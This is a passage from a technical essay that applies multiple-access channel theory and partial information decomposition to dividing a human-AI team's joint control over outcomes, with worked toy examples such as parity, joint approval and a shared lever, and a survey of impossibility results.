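With only left and right, the four pairs of actions lead to four distinguishable results at every distance, so the channel is non-interfering. Adding a "stay" action makes nine pairs. Agents two tiles apart can't collide in one step, so all nine results are distinguishable and coordination adds nothing.

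If the agents are touching, four of the nine action pairs leave both where they are. Only six results are possible, and independent agents can't make them equally likely. If there is one empty tile between them, both may try to step into it. Chance then decides which agent gets there, and the result is the same as if that agent had moved and the other had stayed. Coordinated agents can avoid this action pair and use the other eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Adding "stay" increases the team's capacity in every position, but at short distances the team must coordinate to get the full increase.

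### Dividing the total between the parties

Information theory also offers a division that leaves no joint part at all. On a channel with two senders, the *rate region* is the set of pairs of rates at which both can transmit reliably. Ahlswede and Liao were the first to describe it exactly, as Seshadri and colleagues recount. For given independent input distributions, the human's rate b_H and the AI's rate b_A must satisfy

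b_H ≤ I(H;R|A),
b_A ≤ I(A;R|H),
b_H + b_A ≤ I(H,A;R).

The full region also includes rates the parties can reach by switching between several such distributions. On its outer edge, which usually contains many points, the two rates add up to the independent-action capacity. For any one pair of distributions that reaches this capacity, the human's rate on the edge can lie anywhere from I(H;R) to I(H;R|A). The lower limit holds because the AI's rate can be at most I(A;R|H), so the human's must be at least I(H,A;R) − I(A;R|H), which equals I(H;R) by the chain rule.

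The two ends correspond to the two orders in which a receiver can decode the messages from the outcome. If the receiver decodes the human's message first, it has to treat the AI's actions as noise, so the human gets I(H;R). The receiver then knows the human's actions when it decodes the AI's message, so the AI gets I(A;R|H). The opposite order gives the other end, and alternating between the two orders gives the points in between. On the binary adder, the human gets 0.5 bits at one end and 1 bit at the other, so the human share ranges from a third to two thirds of the 1.5 bits.

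| Case | Independent-action capacity | Coordination gain | Human's rate on the outer edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Joint approval | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Menu with a veto, 3 options | 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Shared lever | 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 1 |
| Binary adder | 1.5 | 0.085 | 0.5 to 1 |

Separate switches and the menu each have only one possible split, because the AI's actions never hide the effect of the human's. In parity, the split depends entirely on the order in which the parties are counted. In joint approval, the split is also ambiguous because many pairs of distributions reach the capacity of 1 bit. If each party signs with probability 0.707, the human's rate lies between 0.38 and 0.62 bits. If the AI always signs and the human signs with probability 0.5, the human's rate is the full 1 bit.

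If the total to be divided is the independent-action capacity, a point on the outer edge meets three of the four requirements for a division: its parts sum to the total, neither part is negative, and a party without influence gets nothing. But when the edge has more than one point, the channel does not determine which one to use.

The region also doesn't provide a way to divide the joint capacity. *Multiple-Access Channel Coding with Non-Signaling Correlations* (2022) drops the requirement of independent actions to obtain an outer bound on the achievable rates, and applies it to the binary adder. With the best correlated actions on the adder, the same three inequalities put the human's rate between 0.67 and 0.92 bits, out of a joint 1.585. On the lever, however, the best correlation is perfect, so each party's push determines the other's. I(H;R|A) and I(A;R|H) are then both zero, and under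 the inequalities both parties' rates must be zero, although the joint capacity is 2.40 bits.

### Coordination gain is not synergistic information

Coordination gain differs from synergistic information, which is the part of the information about an outcome that is available only from both actions together. In the parity example, the coordination gain is zero because two independent fair coins already achieve the full capacity of 1 bit. With those coins, neither action alone gives any information about the light, but the two together determine it, so Capdepuy calculated 1 bit of synergy for this channel. A division that used coordination gain as its joint part would therefore assign parity a joint part of zero.

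The totalistic channel shows the reverse. Coordination raises its capacity from 0.5 bits to 1, but the human and the AI reach 1 bit by always choosing the same action. Anyone who sees either action can then predict the outcome perfectly, so seeing the other adds no information.

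## Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* (PID) divides I(H,A;R) according to what each action reveals about the outcome. With two actions there are four parts:

- *redundant* information (Red), which either party's action supplies by itself
- information *unique* to the human's action (U_H)
- information unique to the AI's action (U_A)
- *synergistic* information (Syn), which only the two actions together supply

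Every such split is for one input distribution p(h,a), and another distribution on the same channel generally gives different parts.

### Three equations in four unknowns

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, set out how the parts have to fit together. For two actions there are three equations:

I(H,A;R) = Red + U_H + U_A + Syn,
I(H;R) = Red + U_H,
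I(A;R) = Red + U_A.

The channel and the input distribution determine the three quantities on the left, but the right has four unknowns, so the equations leave one free. In joint approval with two fair coins, the outcome carries 0.811 bits about the pair of actions and 0.311 bits about each action alone. If the redundant part is x bits, each party has 0.311 − x unique bits and the synergistic part is 0.189 + x bits. Any x from 0 to 0.311 satisfies all three equations without making a part negative.

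Only the difference between synergy and redundancy follows from the equations:

Syn − Red = I(H,A;R) − I(H;R) − I(A;R).

Earlier work used this difference, known as *interaction information*, to measure how variables combine, but its negative values were hard to interpret. Williams and Beer explained that the quantity mixes two kinds of information, and its sign shows only which is larger.

The equations also relate PID to the human's two figures for an AI that acts at random. The unobserved figure, I(H;R), is the sum of unique and redundant information, while the observed figure, I(H;R|A), is the sum of unique and synergistic information. If no part is negative, unique information is therefore at most the smaller of the two figures. When the actions are independent, the observed figure is at least as large as the unobserved one, so synergy is at least as large as redundancy.

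### Adding a definition

To determine all four parts, we need to define one of them. Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each outcome, they calculated how much information each action supplies about it, took the smaller amount, and averaged over the outcomes. This causes a problem when the human and the AI have separate switches, each controlling a different lamp. If fair coins set the switches, knowing the position of either one doubles the probability of the outcome that actually occurs, from 1/4 to 1/2. Each action thus supplies 1 bit about every outcome, and the definition counts that bit as redundant, although each switch affects only its own lamp. The human then has no unique information despite having a private lamp. Critics objected that the definition compares amounts of information without checking whether it is the same information.

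*Minimum mutual information* is simpler still:

Red = min{I(H;R), I(A;R)}.

This is the largest redundancy that leaves both unique parts non-negative, and it always gives the less informative action a unique part of zero. It is wrong in the same way for separate switches.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started with unique information instead. Their definition compares two observers who bet on the outcome, one who sees only the human's action and one who sees only the AI's. The human's action has unique information if the first observer can expect to win more than the second on some bet. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that no such bet exists if and only if the second observer can imitate the first. To do so, the second observer applies a rule, possibly a random one, that turns the AI's action into a stand-in with the same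 statistical relationship to the outcome as the human's action.

Whether such a bet exists depends only on how each action separately relates to the outcome, that is, on p(h,r) and p(a,r). Bertschinger and colleagues assumed that the amount of unique information depends only on these two distributions as well. They then considered every joint distribution Q that agrees with both, and looked for the one in which the pair of actions is least informative:

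I* = min over Q of I_Q(H,A;R), where Q(h,r) = p(h,r) and Q(a,r) = p(a,r).

Whatever the real pair of actions supplies beyond I* is synergy. The other parts follow from the three equations:

Syn = I(H,A;R) − I*,
U_H = I* − I(A;R),
U_A = I* − I(H;R),
Red = I(H;R) + I(A;R) − I*.

All four parts are non-negative. Bertschinger and colleagues also proved that their measure gives the most unique information and the least redundancy and synergy of all continuous, non-negative measures that share their assumption. So if their measure gives the human no unique information, the others don't either.

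The bets show whether unique information is present, but *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) points out that they give no meaning to the amount the formula produces when it isn't zero. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledged this too. A figure of 0.8 unique bits therefore depends on the assumption about pairwise distributions and on the choice of mutual information as the measure.

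### The five cases with fixed inputs

The table shows the results of applying Bertschinger and colleagues' measure to the five test cases. The human and the AI choose independently in every case. In the first three, each chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the menu case, the human blocks one proposal in four and the AI picks each of three options equally often. In the lever case, both push at full power, with P_H = 1 and P_A = 15.

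| Case | I(H,A;R) | Redundant | Unique to the human | Unique to the AI | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint approval | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Menu with a veto | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Shared lever | 2.044 | 0.044 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For parity, Q can be three independent coin flips, one for each action and one for the light. In the real distribution, each action alone is independent of the light, so Q matches both pairwise distributions. Under Q, even the two actions together give no information about the light, so I* is zero and the whole bit is synergistic.

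In joint approval, a payment goes through only with both the human's and the AI's signatures, and each signature is present on a third of blocked payments. Let Q be a distribution in which the two signatures always match. Both are present when the payment goes through. When it is blocked, both are present a third of the time and both are missing two thirds of the time. Q preserves the joint distribution of each signature with the payment. Under Q, the second signature adds no information to the first, so I* = 0.311 bits. Under the actual distribution, the two signatures together carry 0.811 bits about the payment, so the synergy is 0.5 bits.

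However, Q breaks the rule of the channel. With real joint approval, two signatures always release the payment, but under Q they release it only half the time. The distributions in the minimisation preserve each action's relationship to the outcome but can change p(r|h,a), whereas empowerment keeps p(r|h,a) fixed and varies the actions. The team therefore could not achieve I* by behaving differently.

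Minimum mutual information gives the same results for parity, joint approval and the lever. On separate switches, it replaces the two unique bits with one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. On the menu, it assigns no unique information to the human and 0.38 bits to the AI, with 0.81 bits redundant and 0.81 bits synergistic. This result is strange because the human's action can always be determined from the outcome.

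### How independent actions can be redundant

Joint approval has 0.311 redundant bits even though the two coins are independent, because redundancy concerns what the actions reveal about the outcome. If either the human or the AI refuses, someone who sees only that refusal knows that the payment is blocked. In any bet about the payment, someone who sees only the human's action has no advantage over someone who sees only the AI's, or the reverse, so neither action provides unique information.

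The review *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term *mechanistic redundancy* for redundancy that comes from how the sources combine to produce the target. The other cause of redundancy is correlation between the sources. Suppose only the AI's switch controls a lamp, and the human copies the AI. Both actions then reveal the state of the lamp, so the decomposition gives 1 redundant bit, even though the human has no influence on the lamp.

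A measure of control should treat these two teams differently. Under joint approval, either party can block a payment by refusing, so some of the redundant information reflects influence by both. In the copying example, all of it reflects the AI's influence. PID uses only the joint distribution p(h,a,r), and the redundant part alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Unique information is not control

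The human's unique part is zero on the shared lever, even though the human pushes independently of the AI and every push moves the lever. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, proved that the weaker source's unique part is zero whenever the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. This holds for every non-negative decomposition whose unique and redundant parts depend only on the pairwise distributions, all of which reduce to minimum mutual information in this setting.

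With P_H = 1 and P_A = 15, the lever's position has a variance of 17. The calculation is

I(H;R) = 0.5 log₂(17/16) ≈ 0.044,
I(A;R) = 0.5 log₂(17/2) ≈ 1.544,
I(H,A;R) = 0.5 log₂ 17 ≈ 2.044.

The redundancy is the smaller of the first two figures, 0.044 bits. The AI's unique part is 1.544 − 0.044 = 1.5 bits, the human's is 0.044 − 0.044 = 0, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic.

The imitation test explains the zero. Someone who sees only the AI's push can divide it by 15 and add Gaussian noise with variance 14/15. The result has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the lever's position, exactly like the human's push, so it is just as useful for any bet on where the lever is. But calculating this imitation doesn't move the lever, whereas the human's push is one of the causes of its position.

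The table still includes all of the human's influence, but under other headings. Given the AI's push, the human's influence is I(H;R|A) = 0.5 log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, all of which the decomposition counts as synergy. When the two parties are equally strong, neither has any unique information. At P_H = P_A = 7.5, for example, the lever carries 2 bits, of which 0.46 are redundant and 1.54 synergistic.

The word "synergistic" is misleading here as well, because the two pushes add up and neither changes the other's effect. Barrett traced synergy between uncorrelated Gaussian sources to the logarithm in the formula for information. Learning the human's push reduces the variance of the lever's position by 1 whether or not the AI's push is known. If the AI's push is unknown, the variance falls from 17 to 16, which gives 0.044 bits. If it is known, the variance falls from 2 to 1, which gives 0.5 bits.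 If we measured information by the reduction in variance, two independent pushes would have no net synergy.

The zero also depends on the outcome being a single number. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) derives an exact formula for multidimensional Gaussian outcomes. (BROJA is the usual abbreviation for the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues.) The formula gives a set of directions in which to compare the uncertainty each source leaves. In each direction, the source that leaves less is assigned unique information equal to 0.5 log₂ of the ratio between the two remaining variances.

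Suppose the lever has a second axis with its own noise. The human has power 15 and the AI has power 1 on the first axis, and these are swapped on the second. On the first axis, knowing the human's push leaves a variance of 2 and knowing the AI's leaves 16, so the human has 0.5 log₂ 8 = 1.5 unique bits. The AI has the same amount on the second axis. The total is 4.09 bits, of which 3 are unique, 1 is synergistic and 0.09 is redundant. A person therefore has unique information if they are the stronger party in at least one direction, and otherwise has none, however much their pushes matter.

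A party with no influence on the outcome has zero unique information. If p(r|h,a) is the same for every h, then I(H;R|A) = 0, so the human's unique information and the synergy are both zero. Positive unique information therefore indicates that the party's action matters, assuming that the distribution comes from a channel in which the actions cause the outcome. A party's action can still matter when its unique information is zero.

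### Synergy in a channel with two receivers

Tian and Shamai (2025), in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, gave the amount of synergy a meaning in communication. In a *broadcast channel*, one sender transmits a signal T to two receivers. One receiver gets X, the other gets Y, and each has to decode its own message. If the receivers pool what they get, they act as one receiver and can decode up to I(X,Y;T) bits per transmission for a given distribution of T.

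Receivers that can't cooperate do worse, and a bound by the information theorist Hiroshi Sato limits their combined rate. Each decodes from its own signal, so its error rate depends only on how that signal relates to T. Their combined rate therefore can't exceed the limit for any channel with the same two relationships, including the least favourable one. For a fixed pattern of signals, this limit is the same minimum as I*, with T replacing the outcome and X and Y replacing the two actions. Bertschinger and colleagues define synergy as the gap between I(X,Y;T) and this limit, so it is a lower bound on what the receivers gain by cooperating. For Gaussian channels, including those with several dimensions, non-cooperating receivers can reach the limit, and the synergy equals the gain.

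To apply this to a human-AI team, we would have to treat the outcome as the sender and the two actions as the receivers, although in the team itself the human and the AI are the senders and the outcome receives from both. In the parity example, the light would transmit a bit, and the human's and the AI's switches would be two noisy readings of it. Neither reading alone would give any information about the bit, but the two together would determine it. This describes two investigators reconstructing what happened from separate records.

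Tian and Shamai considered interpreting partial information decomposition (PID) through the multiple-access channel, whose two senders match PID's two sources, but rejected the idea. PID concerns inferring one variable from two others, as the receivers of a broadcast do. Also, senders who can't cooperate always choose their signals independently, whereas the sources in PID may be correlated.

Senders and receivers on the same channel can gain quite different amounts from cooperating. In parity, two receivers gain 1 bit by pooling their readings, but two senders gain nothing by coordinating their switches. On the lever with P_H = 1 and P_A = 15, the receivers gain 0.5 bits and the senders gain 0.27.

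### Conditions that conflict

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best. The measures give different values even for separate switches with fair coins. The redundancy is 1 bit by Williams and Beer's definition, 0 by that of Bertschinger and colleagues, and 0.415 bits by a measure based on *shared exclusions*, which counts what two observers can both rule out.

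The shared-exclusions measure also decomposes parity differently. Suppose both switches are at 0 and the light is off. One observer sees the human's switch and the other sees the AI's, so both know that at least one switch is at 0. This rules out only the pair (1,1). Only one of the three remaining pairs leaves the light off, so the probability that it is off falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Because the shared knowledge is misleading, its redundancy is negative, at log₂(2/3) ≈ −0.585 bits. Each party then has 0.585 bits of unique information, which leaves 0.415 bits of synergy. The human's unique information in parity is either zero or more than half a bit, depending on the measure.

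Better definitions can't remove all of this disagreement. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition that satisfies the sum equations can meet all of the following conditions:

1. *Non-negativity.* No part is negative.
2. *Target chain rule.* If the outcome consists of two pieces, R = (R₁, R₂), the redundancy about R is the redundancy about R₁ plus the average redundancy about R₂ once R₁ is known.
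3. *Re-encoding invariance.* Renaming the values of the actions or the outcome changes nothing.

Ordinary mutual information has all three properties. The theorem applies to two or more sources, so it covers a team of one human and one AI.

Two lamps are enough for the proof. The human and the AI each set a switch by tossing a fair coin. The first lamp shows the position of the human's switch, and the second is wired like a staircase light, so flipping either switch changes it. The AI's action gives no information about the first lamp, so there is no redundancy there. The first lamp's state reveals the human's action, so once that state is known, the human's action gives no further information about the second lamp. This step adds no redundancy either, so the total redundancy is 0.

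If we start with the staircase light instead, neither action alone gives any information about it, so the redundancy is again 0. But once we know whether that light is on, we can work out the position of either switch from the other. Each action alone then determines the first lamp, which adds 1 bit of redundancy. The same two lamps therefore have a redundancy of 0 or 1 bit depending on which we consider first, even though their order is only a matter of naming.

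Any two of the three conditions are compatible. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues doesn't satisfy the chain rule, and the shared-exclusions measure doesn't satisfy non-negativity. Matthias and colleagues showed that allowing negative parts isn't enough to resolve the conflict, which remains if we replace non-negativity with two much weaker conditions: a source with no information about the outcome shares none, and two sources that each determine the outcome share all of it. The shared-exclusions measure violates the first of these for parity.

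Losing the chain rule matters for joint empowerment because many outcomes have several pieces, such as the positions of several objects or the states of a system at successive steps. Without the rule, we can't divide the information about each piece separately and add up the results. In the two-lamp example, the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gives each party 1 unique bit when applied to both lamps at once. But it gives 1 bit of synergy, 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information when applied to the staircase light first and then to the other lamp.

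The theorem's proof uses discrete variables. It doesn't rule out a measure that meets all three conditions on a restricted class of distributions, or one defined only for continuous variables such as the pushes on the lever.

### When the AI side is several agents

Several other impossibility results apply only when there are three or more sources. That includes a person working with two AI agents, if we count each agent as a separate source, but not one human working with one AI.

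In the standard example, a human and a first agent each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and a second agent's action is 1 when exactly one of the other two actions is 1. The outcome shows all three actions. Each action alone gives 1 bit of information about the outcome, but the outcome contains only 2 bits in total, because any two actions determine the third.

Matthias and colleagues used this example to prove that, for three or more sources, non-negativity and re-encoding invariance also conflict with the *independent identity property*. Under this property, two independent sources have no redundancy about an outcome that consists of exactly those two sources, as with separate switches. In the example, any two actions are independent and together determine the outcome, so no pair can have any redundancy. The three actions would then provide 3 separate bits, but the total is only 2,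 so some other part must be negative. The theorem strengthens an earlier result in Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), *Reconsidering unique information*, that the two-source measure cannot be extended to more sources in Williams and Beer's scheme without some parts becoming negative. With two sources, the measure satisfies all three conditions.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, drew a different conclusion from the same example. They assumed the following:

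- Redundancy doesn't depend on the order of the sources.
- Adding a source can't increase it.
- For a single source, it equals the mutual information with the outcome.
- The independent identity property holds.
- The sum equations hold for one and two sources.

The parts for all three sources therefore add up to at least 3 bits, more than the total of 2. The argument also assumes that the remaining parts are non-negative, which isn't on the list. Lyu and colleagues blame the contradiction on the requirement that the parts sum to the whole.

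The later paper *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) goes further. It considers outcomes made of separate components, each of which any group of sources reveals either completely or not at all, and labels each component with the smallest groups that reveal it. It then constructs two systems whose outcomes each have three one-bit components, with the same labels in both systems. Each component can be recovered from one source alone or from the other two together. In the first system the components are independent, so the total information is 3 bits. In the second, two components determine the third, so the total is 2 bits. Therefore, for three or more sources, no formula can recover the total from the amounts under each label.

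Williams and Beer's measure still gives a decomposition that sums correctly for any number of sources, and it is never negative. But it must assign different amounts to the two systems, so in at least one of them the parts labelled unique, redundant and synergistic can't match which sources hold which information.

The alternative is to drop the requirement that the parts add up to the mutual information. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) uses an approach of this kind, which extends the imitation test to any number of sources and keeps redundancy and synergy non-negative. Matthias and colleagues object that if the parts don't add up, the approach no longer decomposes anything, and this objection is decisive when the goal is to divide a team's total.

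Another conflict concerns sources that everyone can see. Suppose the human and one agent both see a second agent's action. The information they share should then be whatever that action supplies, plus whatever their own actions share once it is known. Every decomposition satisfies this rule for two sources, but *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that the rule is incompatible with non-negative parts for three or more.

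Even where a consistent measure exists, the number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. Information from three sources splits into 18 parts with only 7 equations to determine them, and information from four sources splits into 166 parts with 15 equations. Some parts are also hard to connect with control, such as information available either from the human alone or from two agents together.

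A simpler solution is to treat all the agents as one party whose action is the list of their actions. This reduces the problem to two sources and suits the question of how much unique information the human has relative to the AI side as a whole. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that the human's unique information can't increase as we include more agents in that list. It can fall far even when the human loses no control. Suppose a lamp follows the human's switch, and there are two agents, neither of which touches the lamp. One agent tosses a coin, and the other watches the human and records whether the switch matches the coin. The human has 1 unique bit relative to either agent alone but none relative to both, because the two records together reveal the position of the switch.

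## Why a capacity has no single information decomposition

Suppose everyone agreed on one PID measure. It still could not divide a team's capacity, for three reasons that hold together:

1. PID divides mutual information at a given input distribution p(h,a).
2. Capacity is a maximum over all input distributions, so it is a property of the channel alone.
3. Several input distributions can reach the same maximum, and their decompositions can differ.

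The channel p(r|h,a) therefore doesn't determine how many bits of its capacity are unique, redundant or synergistic.

Even a synergy measure defined on the channel itself needs an input distribution. Perrone and Ay (2015), in *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels*, measure synergy as the distance between a channel and the nearest channel whose inputs don't interact. They have to average over the inputs to get a single distance.

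### Parity and joint approval

In parity, the light has two states and there is no noise, so an input distribution reaches 1 bit whenever the light is on half the time. In joint approval, a distribution reaches 1 bit whenever both parties approve together half the time. The remaining probability can be split among the three blocked pairs in any proportion. Each row of the table is an optimal distribution, and the figures are in bits.

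| Case | How the parties act | Unique to the human | Unique to the AI | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | AI always chooses 0, human tosses a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | Human always chooses 0, AI tosses a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | Each tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint approval | AI always approves, human tosses a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
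| Joint approval | Human always approves, AI tosses a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint approval | One fair coin decides for both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint approval | Each approves independently with probability 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.617 |

All the rows except the last follow from the three PID equations and the assumption that no part is negative. In the parity case with an AI that always chooses 0, the AI's action reveals nothing about the light, so I(A;R) = 0, and the redundant part and the AI's unique part must both be zero. The human's action determines the light, so I(H;R) = 1 and the whole bit is unique to the human. With two fair coins, neither action alone reveals anything about the light, so all the information is synergistic.

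Allowing negative parts doesn't remove the disagreement. The shared-exclusions measure, which allows them, assigns the human 1 bit of unique information if the AI always chooses 0, but 0.585 bits if both choose by tossing a coin.

The last row does need a measure. When the human approves, the payment goes through with probability 0.707, which leaves 0.872 bits of uncertainty. A human refusal leaves none. So

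I(H;R) = 1 − 0.707 × 0.872 ≈ 0.383,

and I(A;R) is the same. As with fair coins, the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gives neither party any unique information, so the 0.383 bits are redundant and the rest is synergistic.

Other optimal distributions lie between these rows. If the human in parity tosses a fair coin and the AI chooses 1 with probability q, the human has 1 − Ent(q) unique bits and the other Ent(q) bits are synergistic. As q rises from 0 to 1/2, the human's unique part falls from 1 bit to 0, while the team's total stays at 1 bit.

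The results differ so much because a decomposition depends only on the action pairs that occur. If the AI in the parity lamp always chooses 0, the joint distribution p(h,a,r) is the same as for a lamp wired to the human's switch alone. Liardi and colleagues point out that a purely statistical quantity cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce equivalent distributions. PID therefore gives the same result for both lamps, although the AI in the parity lamp could reverse the light at any moment.

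### One outcome distribution, many ways to reach it

Under every optimal input distribution for parity, the light is on half the time. More generally, on any channel with finitely many actions and outcomes, all optimal input distributions produce the same outcome distribution.

1. Write the mutual information as I(H,A;R) = Ent(R) − Σ p(h,a) Ent(R|h,a), where the sum is the average uncertainty that remains about the outcome once both actions are known.
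2. Suppose two input distributions both reach the capacity but produce different outcome distributions. Let the team toss a fair coin to decide which of them to follow.
3. For this mixture, the remaining uncertainty is exactly the average of the two original values. But Ent(R) is larger than the average, because entropy is strictly concave.
4. The mixture would then carry more information than the capacity, which is impossible.

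If the two input distributions produce the same outcome distribution, Ent(R) doesn't increase in step 3, and the mixture is also optimal. A channel therefore has either one optimal input distribution or infinitely many.

Salge, Glackin and Polani note that without noise, any input distribution that makes all reachable outcomes equally likely is optimal. With noise, an input distribution can produce the optimal outcome distribution and still be suboptimal. *The Binomial Channel* (2026) studies a channel whose input is a coin's bias and whose output is the number of heads. For a single toss, the optimal outcome distribution makes heads and tails equally likely. Any input distribution symmetric around 1/2 achieves this, including always choosing a fair coin, which transmits no information.

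*Minoration via Mixed Volumes and Cover's Problem for General Channels* (2020) shows that a channel with full rank cannot have multiple optima. For a team, full rank means that no action pair's outcome probabilities are a weighted sum of those of other pairs, even with negative weights. Separate switches meet this condition because each of the four action pairs has its own outcome. Parity and joint approval can't meet it because they have four pairs and only two outcomes.

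The menu with a veto also has many optima. With three options, the team reaches capacity by accepting each option a quarter of the time and blocking a quarter of the time, regardless of which proposals the human blocks. If the human blocks all three options equally often, the human has 0.81 unique bits. If the human blocks only the first option, the AI has to propose that option half the time, and the human's action becomes partly predictable from the AI's. The human's unique part then falls to 0.5 bits, and 0.31 bits become redundant.

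For the binary adder, Capdepuy and colleagues list an optimum with 0.667 redundant bits, 0.918 synergistic bits and no unique information. But the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have the same sum, so the two parties can move all the probability of (1,0) to (0,1) without changing the total information. Each party then has 0.667 unique bits, 0.252 bits are redundant, and there is no synergy.

The shared lever has only one optimum, in which the pushes are perfectly correlated. Either push alone then gives as much information about the lever as both together, so all 2.40 bits are redundant. The single optimum removes the ambiguity, but it is still odd that the synergy is zero when the team needs both pushes to get 2.40 bits.

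### Choosing one optimum

There are several possible repairs, but the literature search found published counterparts for only two: fixing a reference distribution and decomposing actual behaviour. The other repairs and all the results for the test cases are new analysis.

One rule takes the optimal distribution with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference between actions beyond what the capacity requires. This rule always selects a single distribution, because mixing two different optima with equal entropy would produce another optimum with more entropy than either. In parity, it makes all four action pairs equally likely, so the whole bit is synergistic. Under joint approval, it gives double approval a probability of 1/2 and each blocked pair 1/6, which yields 0.459 redundant bits and 0.541 synergistic bits.

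Software can apply this rule without anyone choosing it. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for computing empowerment, starts with an input distribution and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with more distinctive outcomes. Programmers often start it with all actions equally likely, and on a channel without noise it then reaches the optimum of greatest entropy in one step. But Salge, Glackin and Polani note that any starting distribution works if every action has a nonzero probability. Suppose the program for parity starts with the human equally likely to choose 0 or 1 and the AI choosing 1 with a probability of 1 per cent. This distribution is already optimal, so the algorithm stays there, and the human has 0.919 unique bits instead of the zero that a uniform start gives.

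The rule's result also depends on how we list the actions. If the human under joint approval gets a second "refuse" button that does exactly what the first one does, there are five blocked pairs instead of three, and the greatest-entropy rule gives each a probability of 1/10. The human then refuses more often, and the human's unique part rises from 0 to 0.214 bits, although nobody's influence has changed.

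Another option is to allow only independent actions. This gives a single optimum for the menu, the binary adder and the lever. It doesn't help with parity, where all three distributions in the table are already independent. Under joint approval, it excludes the row in which one coin flip determines both actions, but the human's unique part can still be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The restriction also lowers the total on channels with a coordination gain, from 2.40 bits to 2 for the lever. And the proof that all optima share one outcome distribution no longer applies, since a mixture of two independent distributions is usually correlated.

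### Reporting the range

We could instead report the smallest and largest values of each part over all optimal distributions. The table gives these values for the five cases, using joint capacity and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues. The menu has three options, and the lever has P_H = 3 and P_A = 12.

| Case | Unique to the human | Unique to the AI | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
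| Separate switches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 1 |
| Joint approval | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Menu with a veto | 0.5 to 0.81 | 1.19 | 0 to 0.31 | 0 |
| Shared lever | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 0 |

Parity has the most redundancy when both parties choose 0 half the time and each chooses 1 alone a quarter of the time. Joint approval has the most synergy when the parties never refuse together and each is responsible for half of the blocked payments.

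The ranges avoid an arbitrary choice between optima. They also distinguish parity from joint approval, since only joint approval can be entirely redundant. For the menu, the human's unique part is 25 to 41 per cent of the team's 2 bits. But for parity and joint approval, it ranges from zero to the team's whole capacity, so the range excludes no possible value. The ends of the ranges also can't be combined into a single decomposition, because different parts reach their largest values at different distributions.

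Ranges share a more serious problem with every method that relies on optimal distributions, which is that a slight change in the channel can rule out distributions that were optimal. Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022), in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions*, describe a channel with three inputs and two outputs. The first input always gives the first output, and the other two always give the second. An optimal distribution uses the first input half the time and splits the other half between the remaining two in any proportion. If one of those two becomes even slightly unreliable, the only optimal distribution never uses it.

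The same thing happens in joint approval. Suppose a payment goes through one time in a million when the AI refuses, whatever the human does. The parties can then reach a full bit only if the AI always approves and the human decides by coin toss, so the whole bit is unique to the human. If the human's refusals sometimes fail instead, the whole bit is unique to the AI. If the fault affects only payments that exactly one party refuses, the parties must always act alike, and the whole bit is redundant. The capacity is 1 bit in all three cases, and each range shrinks to a single value.

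Nobody can measure a real channel precisely enough to exclude such faults. Boche and colleagues used this sensitivity to prove that no algorithm can compute an optimal input distribution for every channel with at least three inputs and two outputs, or even approximate one to within a given error. Two parties with two actions each already give a joint channel four inputs. Algorithms can, however, compute the capacity itself to any desired precision.

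### Fixing a reference distribution

Choosing a reference distribution in advance avoids the search for an optimum. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for causal systems in general, setting each input independently with all its values equally likely. The information each input carries alone about the outcome counts as unique, and any information the inputs carry together beyond the sum of these amounts counts as synergistic. Both parts are always non-negative when the inputs are independent.

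For joint approval, the method gives each party 0.311 unique bits and leaves 0.189 synergistic bits. The total is 0.811 bits, less than the capacity of 1 bit. Duplicate buttons change the result here too. If the human has a second "refuse" button, they approve only a third of the time, so the total falls to 0.650 bits and the AI's unique part to 0.191 bits, although the capacity is still 1 bit.

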